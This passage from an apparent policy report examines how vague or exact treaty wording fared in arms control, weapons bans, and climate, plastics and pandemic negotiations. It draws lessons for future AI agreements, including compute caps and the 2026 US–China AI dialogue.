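The SALT II treaty of June 1979 defined a heavy missile as one with a greater launch weight or throw-weight (the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them) than the heaviest light missile either side had deployed by the date of signature (text in Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, 1979). That missile was the SS-19, so the Soviet Union had largely settled the meaning of "heavy" through what it chose to build. The definition came after the Interim Agreement had expired in October 1977, and SALT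 II never entered into force, although both governments observed its main limits for some years.

SALT II also clarified the rule on enlarging silos. The 1972 limit of 15 percent did not make clear whether a party could increase both the width and the depth of a silo by that much. Increasing both by 15 percent adds 52 percent to the silo's volume, while increasing only the width adds 32 percent. SALT II replaced the earlier limit with a 32 percent limit on the increase in volume.

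### What the Standing Consultative Commission could do

The two governments discussed the SS-19 in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body they set up in December 1972. It met in private in Geneva at least twice a year. Its mandate covered suspected breaches and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so either side could ask about something odd without accusing the other of cheating. The commission had no judge, and every outcome needed both governments' consent.

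It seems to have worked fairly well for small disputes. In 1973 the Americans saw the Soviet Union building silos of a new design, which would have been a breach if they were for missiles. Soviet officials said the silos were launch control centres, and by 1977 American intelligence agreed. A Soviet air defence radar also appeared to be tracking long-range missiles, which might have counted as testing it "in an ABM mode", meaning as part of a missile defence. The Soviet side denied this, but the tracking stopped shortly after the Americans complained. The Soviet Union objected to shelters of about 2,700 square feet that American crews put over missile silos during construction. The United States said the shelters protected the work from the weather, but cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

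Graybeal knew of only one clear Soviet violation, and it concerned an exact rule. Under procedures the commission drew up in 1974, each side had four months to dismantle an old launcher after its replacement went to sea for trials. In early 1976 the Soviet Union missed this deadline for 41 launchers. It admitted this before the Americans could raise it, promised to finish by 1 June and agreed not to send out more replacement submarines until it had done so. The State Department reported that the Soviet Union kept both promises, though a newspaper column citing intelligence documents said the work was finished in October. The four-month deadline left the Soviet side little to argue about, whereas the disputes over "ABM mode" and "deliberate concealment" ended when one side changed its conduct without admitting anything.

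Graybeal nevertheless thought that negotiators could be too specific. He considered clear definitions essential for the limits themselves. But an exact definition of testing in an ABM mode would have encouraged the Soviet Union to design tests that fell just outside it, and an exact definition of concealment would have revealed which Soviet signals American intelligence needed to read. This is a good argument for some vagueness in clauses that protect monitoring, where a complaint leads to discussion rather than a penalty.

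### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The other agreement of May 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defences against long-range missiles. Its negotiators settled some terms by asking each other what they meant. In May 1971 the American delegation said it understood a ban on "mobile" land-based defences to cover any launcher or radar that was not a permanent, fixed type. It raised the point again in January 1972, and the Soviet delegation agreed in April.

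Future technologies were harder to regulate because nobody could yet describe them. The two sides agreed to discuss specific limits on defences based on "other physical principles" if anyone created them. Article V separately banned the development, testing and deployment of all space-based defences. The treaty did not specify how the two provisions related to each other.

In October 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to develop defences such as lasers in space, announced a new reading of the treaty. Article II described a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The administration argued that Article V therefore covered only those components, so the United States could test lasers in space and would have to discuss limits only before deploying them. On the traditional reading, Article V covered space-based defences of every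 kind. Many senators and several of the treaty's American negotiators objected. The administration insisted that its reading was correct but kept its programme within the traditional one, to which the Clinton administration formally returned in July 1993.

The treaty's rules on radars were much more exact. Each side could build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory and facing outward. For large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres could not exceed three million. This limit did not apply to radars for tracking objects in space.

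In 1983 American intelligence discovered a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the edge of Soviet territory and facing across it. The Soviet government claimed that the radar was for tracking space objects. Satellite photographs could show its position and direction but not its purpose. Katayev (1986), an official of the Communist Party's Central Committee, acknowledged in an internal note that the radar contradicted Article VI because its antenna faced inland. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*, the Soviet government's chief arms control expert still rejected the charge in July 1988, but offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years.

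In September 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze conceded to the American secretary of state that the installation was an early-warning radar and that its builders had chosen the site for convenience and to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). He admitted the violation publicly in October, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported the following May that demolition had begun. The exact rule gave Katayev a test he could apply at his desk and left the Soviet Union with a weak case once its leaders wanted a new treaty on strategic weapons, but it did not prevent the breach or a six-year dispute.

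A third dispute concerned defences against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty did not limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation* explains that the treaty drew no precise line between these defences and the ones it limited. The line mattered more as shorter-range defences improved. The United States, Russia and three other successors of the Soviet Union negotiated one in the Standing Consultative Commission and signed it in September 1997, 25 years after the treaty was signed. The parties could not test systems with interceptors faster than 3 kilometres a second against missiles that flew faster than 5 kilometres a second or had a range above 3,500 kilometres, according to the Arms Control Association's *SCC Parties Sign Agreements On Multilateralization, TMD Systems*. The agreed line never took effect. The Clinton administration did not submit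 the agreements to the Senate, as the Congressional Research Service (2001) noted, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002.

### An exact limit that nobody could measure

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty should have been easier to apply than either of the 1972 agreements. It banned underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it in a few months and signed it on 3 July 1974.

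The two sides had not settled how to measure an explosion's yield. Each had to estimate the other's yields from distant seismographs, and the strength of the signal depends on the rock as well as the explosion. The hard rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried seismic waves better than the rock under the American site in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size looked bigger in Kazakhstan.

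Seismic magnitude rises by roughly 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield. If analysts' correction for the rock is off by 0.2 magnitude units, their yield estimate is off by a factor of about 1.85. They could then mistake a lawful test at the 150-kiloton limit for one of about 277 kilotons, or conclude that an unlawful 277-kiloton test was within the limit.

The negotiators had foreseen the problem. A protocol to the treaty required both sides to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests, which would have let each calibrate its estimates. But the exchange was to happen only after ratification, which American critics opposed partly because they thought the limit could not be verified. The two governments also accepted a vague exception to the exact limit. Because designers cannot predict a yield precisely, one or two "slight, unintended" breaches a year would not count as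 violations.

Both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime, but in 1984 the Reagan administration reported that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Many seismologists disagreed because they thought the official method overestimated the size of Soviet tests.

The dispute ended when the measurements improved, without any change to the 150-kiloton limit. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. A new protocol in June 1990 provided for on-site measurement of the larger tests, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than sixteen years after signature. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier.

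In the earlier model of cheating, exact wording raises r, the chance that others recognise a breach once they have discovered the act. Here the wording was about as exact as it could be, and the Americans detected the explosions easily, but r stayed low because they could not tell whether a test exceeded the limit. The model also leaves out false accusations, which made each side trust the other somewhat less. A compute cap could lead to similar quarrels if outsiders had to estimate the size of a training run from, for example, a data centre's electricity use.

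### "Zero yield" from 1996 to 2026

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but it does not define a nuclear explosion or set a size threshold. Talks began in January 1994, and the treaty opened for signature two years and eight months later, in September 1996. The nuclear powers at first considered allowing very small explosions but could not agree on how small. In August 1995 the United States and France backed a ban on explosions of any size, and the other nuclear powers came to accept this "zero-yield" standard. The American government considered a technical definition unnecessary and probably problematic. Trying to write one could have reopened the argument about small explosions.

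The zero-yield standard is more precise than the treaty's text. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes that the treaty permits subcritical experiments, in which the chain reaction dies out. In a supercritical experiment, the chain reaction grows and releases energy. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, explains that this would violate a zero-yield ban even in the very small experiments known as hydronuclear.

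A hydronuclear experiment might release as much energy as 2 kilograms of TNT, but the treaty's designers wanted its monitoring network to detect explosions of about one kiloton, 500,000 times as much, anywhere in the world. The network can often detect smaller explosions than that. A party can also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method known as decoupling.

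In 2019 American officials began to voice suspicions about low-yield nuclear testing by Russia and China. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the United States to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order could have meant explosions, subcritical experiments or missile flight tests. A few days later his energy secretary described the planned tests as "noncritical", which would keep them within the zero-yield standard.

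On 6 February 2026, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests and prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno said one test took place on 22 June 2020 and claimed China had used decoupling to hide it. Eleven days after the speech, another American official called the test "yield-producing", according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

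The international monitoring body replied that it had no evidence of a test on that date, according to *Nuclear Weapons Test Monitor Finds No Evidence for US Claim*. This doesn't refute the accusation, because the network couldn't detect a small enough explosion. PISM (2026), a Polish institute of international affairs, considers the dispute hard to resolve objectively because of the time that has passed and the lack of an inspection. The treaty provides for on-site inspections only once it is in force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have never ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

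The treaty's failure to define "nuclear explosion" has so far caused less trouble than one might expect. DiNanno argued that China concealed its tests because it knew they violated its commitments, so he was not accusing it of interpreting the term differently. The two governments disagree about what happened in June 2020, which a definition would not resolve. A definition might still help if a government ever admitted to a hydronuclear experiment but claimed that the energy released was too small to count as an explosion.

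### Two weapons bans with the same test of purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention both use a general purpose criterion, which bans an activity by its purpose instead of listing forbidden items. Article I of the biological convention bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may keep a small amount of anthrax to develop a vaccine, but not a tonne. The biological convention sets no numerical limits and has no inspectors. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

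Leaving out inspections made the Biological Weapons Convention quick to negotiate. The Soviet Union opposed intrusive checks, and Western governments doubted that biological weapons had much military value. Britain presented a draft in July 1969, the convention opened for signature in April 1972, and it entered into force in March 1975.

The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositaries, then ran a large secret biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised suspicions the following year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. The programme went so far beyond any peaceful purpose that nobody could have used the convention's wording to defend it, but other governments had no way to inspect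 it. The parties negotiated an inspection protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, and they have not agreed on one since.

The chemical convention took much longer. A working group started in Geneva in 1980. The convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. It bans toxic chemicals unless a party intends them for permitted purposes and holds them in types and quantities that fit those purposes. It also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check.

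The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is on the convention's schedules. Chlorine is on none of them because industry uses so much of it, but it becomes a chemical weapon when an air force drops it on a town. Investigators found that Syria's air force did this after the country joined the convention in 2013. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018 was not on the schedules either, but using it was already illegal. In November 2019 the parties added Novichok agents to the schedules, in the first such change since the convention took effect. The change entered into force in June 2020 and brought these agents under the rules on declarations and inspections.

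The criterion can also be ambiguous. One permitted purpose is "law enforcement including domestic riot control". In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments disagreed for years about whether law enforcement could include the use of such chemicals. In December 2021, almost 29 years after the treaty was signed, the parties decided by majority vote that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system was inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia was among the states that voted against the decision.

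The number of breaches found under each convention is a poor measure of how well it worked, partly because inspections uncover breaches that might otherwise go unnoticed. Inspectors under the chemical convention also confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile by July 2023, and nobody can give a comparable assurance about biological weapons. Still, the parties have never used their right to demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that governments tend not to use such inspections when a great power backs the suspected state.

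They also see two difficulties in copying the chemical model for AI. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge purpose or capability far more often. The chemical rules have lasted because the weapons have hardly changed. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so a list that went 22 years without an addition, as the chemical one did, would be of little use.

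### How long the rules took

| Disputed rule | Talks opened | Signed | Time to signature | What happened next | Time to a working rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heavy" missiles (SALT I) | November 1969 | May 1972 | 2.5 years | Defined in June 1979, in a treaty that never took effect | Never; 9.6 years to a definition |
| Radar sites (ABM Treaty) | November 1969 | May 1972 | 2.5 years | In force October 1972; Soviet breach admitted in 1989 | 2.9 years |
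| Space-based defences (ABM Treaty) | November 1969 | May 1972 | 2.5 years | United States returned to the traditional reading in July 1993 | 23.7 years |
| Shorter-range defences (ABM Treaty) | November 1969 | May 1972 | 2.5 years | Line agreed in September 1997 but never in force | Never |
| 150-kiloton limit | Spring 1974 | July 1974 | A few months | In force with on-site measurement in December 1990 | About 16.5 years |
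| "Nuclear explosion" (CTBT) | January 1994 | September 1996 | 2.7 years | Not in force | None yet |
| Biological weapons | July 1969 | April 1972 | 2.7 years | In force March 1975, without inspections | 5.7 years, for obvious cases only |
| Chemical weapons | March 1980 | January 1993 | 12.8 years | In force April 1997, with inspections | 17.1 years; longer for law enforcement |

The 150-kiloton limit and the chemical convention took about the same time to become working rules, although the limit took a few months to sign and the convention almost thirteen years. The chemical negotiators worked out inspections before signature, while the two nuclear powers left most of that work until later. The two powers still had to do it, but in the meantime they had a limit that both said they would respect.

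Exact wording helped when the other side could observe the relevant facts, such as the radar's position or the Soviet Union's late dismantling of launchers. It helped much less with the yield of an explosion or the purpose of a radar, which nobody could observe from outside.

The dates also suggest that politics mattered more than drafting. The Soviet Union admitted the Krasnoyarsk violation in 1989, the threshold treaty took effect in 1990, Russia acknowledged the truth about Sverdlovsk in 1992, and the chemical convention opened for signature in 1993. These events came as the Cold War was ending, when Moscow wanted better relations with the West and had less to gain from secrecy. The main dispute to end earlier was over what counted as a "heavy" missile, and it ended because the United States accepted a definition that allowed the SS-19.

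## Climate and other regimes: what was left open and how long it took to settle

Most of the arms control disputes involved two governments. Nearly every state has taken part in the climate talks, where governments have tried, since 1991, a vague aim, exact targets, and a treaty that sets exact procedures but leaves the substance open. More recent talks on plastics and pandemics show what can happen when governments leave a central question open in the mandate or postpone it until after they agree on the main text.

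### The emissions aim of 1992

Talks on the UN climate convention opened in February 1991. The European Community wanted industrialised countries to promise to bring their carbon dioxide emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States refused any binding target.

The compromise in Article 4.2 splits the European target across two paragraphs. The first recognises that returning to "earlier levels" of emissions by the end of the decade would help, but doesn't specify a base year. The second requires industrialised countries to report on their policies "with the aim of returning individually or jointly to their 1990 levels", but sets no deadline. European governments could read the two together as a target, while the United States could argue that the only firm duties were to adopt policies and report on them.

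Governments adopted the convention in May 1992, fifteen months after talks opened, and it entered into force in March 1994. American greenhouse gas emissions in 2000 were roughly 14 percent above their 1990 level, but the convention's wording gave other governments little basis for calling this a breach.

A more precise text existed in 1992, but the United States, then the world's largest emitter, would not have signed it. The realistic choice was therefore between a vague aim and a convention without the United States. The convention was more exact in requiring governments to publish inventories of their emissions, and negotiators later needed these figures to write numerical targets.

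### Kyoto's exact targets

In April 1995 the parties decided that the aims in Article 4.2 were inadequate and opened talks on a protocol, which they adopted in Kyoto in December 1997. Each industrialised country accepted a numerical limit on its average emissions for 2008 to 2012, such as 7 percent below 1990 levels for the United States and 8 percent for the European Union. Kassab and Zaki gave the Kyoto Protocol twice the precision score of the later Paris Agreement.

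The Kyoto talks took two years and eight months, so exact wording did not make them especially slow. Most of the delay came afterwards. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining a protocol that set no limits for developing countries, and in 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto text. The protocol could enter into force only if it was ratified by industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 percent and Russia for about 17 percent, so the other countries could reach only 47 percent on their own. Without the United States, the protocol therefore needed Russia's ratification, and it did not enter into force until February 2005.

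The Kyoto Protocol's emissions targets depended on counting rules that negotiators had left for later, such as how much credit a country could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. Governments settled most of these rules in Marrakesh in November 2001, when they nearly doubled Russia's forest allowance. The effect of a compute threshold could change in the same way if the parties agreed on the number before agreeing on how to count FLOP.

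All 36 countries that remained bound by their Kyoto Protocol targets throughout the first commitment period met them, although nine had to buy credits from abroad. But the targets for Russia and Ukraine were far above what they emitted after their economies collapsed, so these two governments had promised very little. Canada's exact limit made it obvious that the country would miss its target by a wide margin, but did not prevent it from withdrawing shortly before the period ended.

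### Firm procedure and open substance in Paris

The talks that led to the Paris Agreement began in Durban in December 2011 with a dispute over whether the result would be legally binding. *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (Bodansky, 2016) says that the governments resolved it with "a formulation whose meaning no one understood". This open mandate allowed the talks to proceed, and the parties had a treaty four years later. It probably helped that they could make some provisions binding and others not. Two rival readings of a single word seldom allow such a compromise.

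Rajamani, in *The 2015 Paris Agreement*, describes the agreement as a mix of hard, soft and non-obligations with blurred boundaries. The firmest duties are procedural. Each party "shall" prepare a national contribution (a plan for limiting its emissions) and must submit a new one every five years. Each government decides how much to cut, although every contribution is expected to go further than the last and to reflect the party's "highest possible ambition".

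A dispute over one verb nearly derailed the Paris Agreement on the last day of negotiations. Earlier drafts of Article 4.4 said that developed countries "should" take the lead with economy-wide emission targets, but the final draft used "shall". The American delegation objected because a binding target might have required Senate approval. Bodansky (2015) reported in *Is the Paris Agreement Historic?* that the closing plenary was delayed by more than an hour. The organisers then restored "should" as a correction of an error, and the parties adopted the agreement at about 7:30 that evening.

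This change differed from the devices that Biniaz catalogued for leaving a point open, because "should" is no vaguer than "shall". It makes it fairly clear that the targets are not a legal duty, so nobody signed under a misunderstanding. The precise binding text was in the draft for a few hours, and the realistic alternative to "should" was again an agreement without the United States. Even with the softer verb, the United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026.

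The Paris Agreement entered into force in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption. Governments have mostly met the firm procedural duty to submit new contributions, but often late. Fewer than one in ten submitted one by the February 2025 deadline, though more than a hundred had done so by the end of the year. In substance, the contributions together still fall well short of limiting warming to 1.5°C. This pattern fits the finding on the Paris Principles that governments attend to firm tasks and neglect flexible ones, but the wording can't fully explain it, because cutting emissions also costs far more than writing a plan.

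In an essay on the Paris conference, Bodansky notes that two decades of research have produced no definitive answer on how much legal force matters by itself. He writes that precision and transparency can also make a significant difference, and that making an agreement binding can backfire if it leads states to promise less or stay out.

### Nine years to finish the carbon market rules

Article 6 of the Paris Agreement lets one country pay for emission cuts in another and count them towards its own contribution. The parties agreed on the principle in 2015 and left most of the rules for later. They hoped to finish these rules in December 2018 along with the rest of the agreement's rulebook, but failed then and again in 2019. They agreed on the main rules in Glasgow in November 2021 and settled the last major details in Baku in November 2024.

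The main dispute was over double counting. Suppose two countries each emit 100 million tonnes and promise to cut that to 90 million. One builds wind farms, reduces its emissions to 90 million tonnes and sells the other country credits for the 10 million tonnes it cut. If both count that cut, both meet their targets, but together they emit 190 million tonnes instead of the promised 180 million. To prevent this, the seller must add the 10 million tonnes back to its own accounts and find another cut. Brazil argued for years that sellers under the new UN-supervised market should not always have to do this, even though Article 6 already prohibited double counting in that market. The prohibition was fairly clear, but it depended on accounting rules that nobody had written.

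Governments also argued about whether they could use old Kyoto-period credits, and whether traders should pay a levy to help poor countries adapt. In Glasgow they required the accounting adjustment for credits that the seller's government authorises for use towards another country's contribution. They also admitted some of the old credits and set a 5 percent levy in the UN-supervised market. They left other rules unsettled until 2024, including when a government could withdraw its authorisation after a sale.

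Negotiators in Paris had no agreed set of market rules to adopt, and some governments opposed carbon markets altogether. The realistic alternative to deferring the rules was probably to leave markets out of the agreement. The delay left buyers unsure for years which credits would count, although Switzerland and Thailand completed a first transfer under a bilateral deal before the Baku decisions.

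### What the International Court of Justice added

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly, urged by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. The court gave its advisory opinion unanimously in July 2025.

The court rejected the argument, made by several large emitters, that the climate treaties left the content of each national contribution to the government that wrote it. It treated "highest possible ambition" as a legal standard that limits a government's discretion, and held that each contribution must be capable of adequately advancing the agreement's temperature goal. It also held that parties must use due diligence in pursuing their plans, which includes regulating private companies.

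The Paris Agreement refers to keeping warming "well below" 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The court found that 1.5°C had become the parties' primary goal, relying on decisions they had adopted by consensus at later conferences (see the first section on this use of later agreements). It also held that states outside the treaties still have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate.

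The opinion is not binding and sets no numerical target for any country, so two governments could still disagree about whether a 50 percent emissions cut is ambitious enough. But almost ten years after Paris, it gave the agreement's open terms more content than some signatories had wanted. The General Assembly can request such an opinion by majority vote, without the consent of the states most affected. A government that accepts an ambiguous clause on AI because it expects to control the interpretation should therefore allow for the possibility that someone else will ask a court to interpret it.

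### The plastics mandate and the "full life cycle"

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly opened talks on a plastics treaty and asked for a text by the end of 2024. According to edie's *The UN plastics treaty*, 175 nations agreed to the mandate. The mandate called for an approach covering the "full life cycle" of plastic and for the promotion of sustainable production through measures such as product design and waste management. Most governments understood this to include limits on how much plastic companies make. Oil producers and some others took it to cover the design and disposal of plastic, but not the quantity.

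The negotiators did not share one reading of the mandate. Down To Earth reported that Russia considered emissions from virgin polymers, the newly made raw material, to be outside it, while China and Iran struck the words "across the life cycle" from a draft provision. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2026), a campaign group, nevertheless insists that the mandate "was unambiguous". The ordinary meaning of "full life cycle" seems to favour that view, since a product's life starts with its manufacture.

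The disagreement continued past the deadline. Talks in Busan, South Korea, ended in December 2024 without a treaty, and the chair's text from that meeting had no article on scope. The governments tried again in Geneva in August 2025. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025) lists the coverage of production among the most intractable issues, along with who would pay. Governments disputed even the title of the article on production, which had both "supply" and "sustainable production" in brackets.

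Two days before the meeting ended, the chair circulated a draft with no provisions on scope or sustainable production. Dozens of delegations objected, though India considered it a good enough starting point. The chair produced a revised draft shortly before 1 a.m. on the last day. Nigeria complained that the revision crossed its red lines by including global caps on production, and the meeting ended without agreement on either draft.

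The open mandate hurt the talks because it let opponents of limits on plastic production say that the subject was outside the negotiators' authority, without having to argue that limits were a bad idea. Iran said the same of harmful chemicals in plastic. Governments had never settled whether they could vote on the text if consensus failed, so a few of them could hold this position indefinitely and block the text.

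The next official session lasted one day and dealt with administration, according to Packaging Insights' *New UN Global Plastics Treaty document omits accountability mechanisms, NGO warns*. A new chair, Julio Cordano of Chile, then held informal talks and published an "Aid to Negotiations", which he described as neither negotiated nor agreed. CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reported his hopes for a deal at the next full session, planned for Nairobi in March 2027.

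His latest version deals with production more openly. Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch*, a campaign group's statement from December 2026, quotes a scope clause under which the treaty would not apply to "[levels of] production" of plastic polymers in their primary forms. The brackets mark words still in dispute. Keeping them would prevent the treaty from capping the quantity of plastic but might still let it regulate how factories make it, while deleting them would rule out both.

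An exact mandate that included production caps was probably not available in 2022, because the same oil producers would have opposed it. A narrower mandate was available, since Japan had proposed talks limited to plastic pollution in the sea. A treaty on that subject might well exist by now, but it might not have been worth having. Richard Thompson, a marine biologist quoted in Blick's *Le futur traité sur le plastique indigne les scientifiques*, sees no point in agreeing on something too weak to work. The broad mandate kept production on the agenda, but it has so far led to almost five years of talks without a treaty.

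### The missing annex to the Pandemic Agreement

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement, and adopted one in May 2025. They could do so only because they had put off the hardest subject, which was the terms for sharing dangerous new pathogens and the vaccines and drugs developed from them. Poorer countries want a guarantee that they will receive some of those vaccines and drugs if they share samples and genetic data. Richer countries want researchers to get the data quickly and with few conditions.

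Article 12 of the text, reproduced in WHO (2025), establishes a system for both kinds of sharing but leaves its definitions, terms and "legal nature" to an annex. The article is more exact about what manufacturers must provide. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer must give the WHO access to a target of 20 percent of its production as it is made, with at least 10 percent as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. A company that made 100 million doses would donate at least 10 million and reserve up to about 10 million more. But the article does not require any company to participate, so the number of doses the WHO could count on depends on contracts and conditions that governments have yet to agree on.

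The governments dealt with the gap more openly than drafters of ambiguous texts usually do. They assigned the annex to a working group with a deadline of May 2026 and barred anyone from signing the agreement until the annex was ready, so no government could join on its own interpretation of the missing terms. Eleven countries still abstained, according to Third World Network (2025), some of them because the annex did not exist yet.

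The working group missed its deadline, and the members extended it by up to a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing models from July 2026. The African countries' model would leave samples and raw data under the control of the countries that provide them and bind users from the start. The European Union's model would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules, with more flexible access. Both models include binding contracts, but the governments disagree about when a user's obligations should begin and how much of each contract the annex should specify.

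Member states have not finished the definitions either. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that negotiators were still discussing the term "pathogen with pandemic potential" in the September round, including whether to exclude influenza viruses. After another round in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. Sixty states must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026) reported that Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, told AFP in May 2026 that this could be two to three years away.

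One proposed compromise would leave the data open and attach the conditions to the products, so that a company would have to sign a contract before selling a vaccine in a participating country. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) also reports the objection that poorer countries would lose their leverage once a company had the data. The United States, which has left the WHO, is making its own deals to trade health aid for pathogen data. Each deal gives a country another way to get help and may weaken the common system before it exists.

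Governments had no precise text on sharing in May 2025, and since they still cannot agree on one, they are unlikely to have done so sooner with the whole treaty open. Without deferral, they would probably have adopted no text at all. But although the treaty has been adopted, none of its duties are in force yet. This case also weakens part of the argument for annexes, because naming a body and a deadline makes clear what remains open but doesn't make governments agree on time. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by including its first limits at signature.

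### How long the open questions lasted

The table counts from the start of talks, or from the decision to hold them.

| Question | Talks opened | Text adopted | Time to signature | What happened next | Time to a working rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions aim of 1992 | February 1991 | May 1992 | 1.3 years | Never settled; Kyoto's targets took effect in February 2005 | 14 years, for Kyoto's members only |
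| Kyoto targets | April 1995 | December 1997 | 2.7 years | In force February 2005 | 9.9 years |
| Paris duty to submit contributions | December 2011 | December 2015 | 4 years | In force November 2016 | 4.9 years |
| Paris "highest possible ambition" | December 2011 | December 2015 | 4 years | Advisory opinion in July 2025 | None yet; 13.6 years to a partial answer |
| Paris carbon markets | December 2011 | December 2015 | 4 years | Main rules in November 2021, the rest in November 2024 | 12.9 years |
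| Plastic production | March 2022 | None | None yet | Next session in March 2027 | None yet |
| Pathogen sharing | December 2021 | May 2025, without the annex | 3.5 years to adoption; not yet open for signature | Annex due in May 2027 | None yet |

These delays probably overstate how long two governments would need, since most of the decisions in practice required consensus among almost 200 states.

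A delay could do much more harm with AI, though. Emissions are hard to hide, because analysts can estimate them from fuel statistics and check some of them by satellite. Canada's excess was visible for years before the country left Kyoto. Emissions also do their damage slowly, and one country's excess over a year adds only slightly to the warming. A prohibited training run would probably be quicker and easier to hide.

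Climate negotiators could also take from 2015 to 2024 to settle the rules for carbon markets because a tonne of carbon dioxide stayed the same throughout. By contrast, the computation used to train frontier models would grow about 260,000-fold in nine years if it kept doubling every six months, though that pace may well not last.

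## Agreements on AI so far

Governments have not yet agreed on any limit on training or deploying frontier AI. Some have agreed to discuss its risks, report incidents to each other, or protect human rights when they use AI, and AI companies have made their own pledges. These agreements are too few and too recent for statistical analysis, but they show what negotiators leave open when the subject is AI itself.

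### "SI" in Washington and "AI" in Beijing

In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold a government dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade talks, took charge of it. Their teams held a first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. At a summit in Washington later that month, the presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments reached this agreement in only four months, but it was very modest.

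The governments published separate accounts. The White House released a fact sheet late on 25 September, which The Korea Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese version the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
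| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text doesn't use it, although China's foreign ministry had said it respected the American change of name, according to *AI合作机制偏美方思路* in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

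Trump seems to use "SI" for the same technology as "AI". He says in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that he dislikes "artificial" because it makes the intelligence sound fake. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, as the MIRI draft does. Under that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" would cover few if any of the systems now in use, whereas "AI incidents" would include them all. Governments are unlikely to insist on the narrower definition for a telephone line. In a treaty that limited the training of "SI", however, a government could use it to escape nearly the whole agreement, so the drafters would need to define the term or choose another one.

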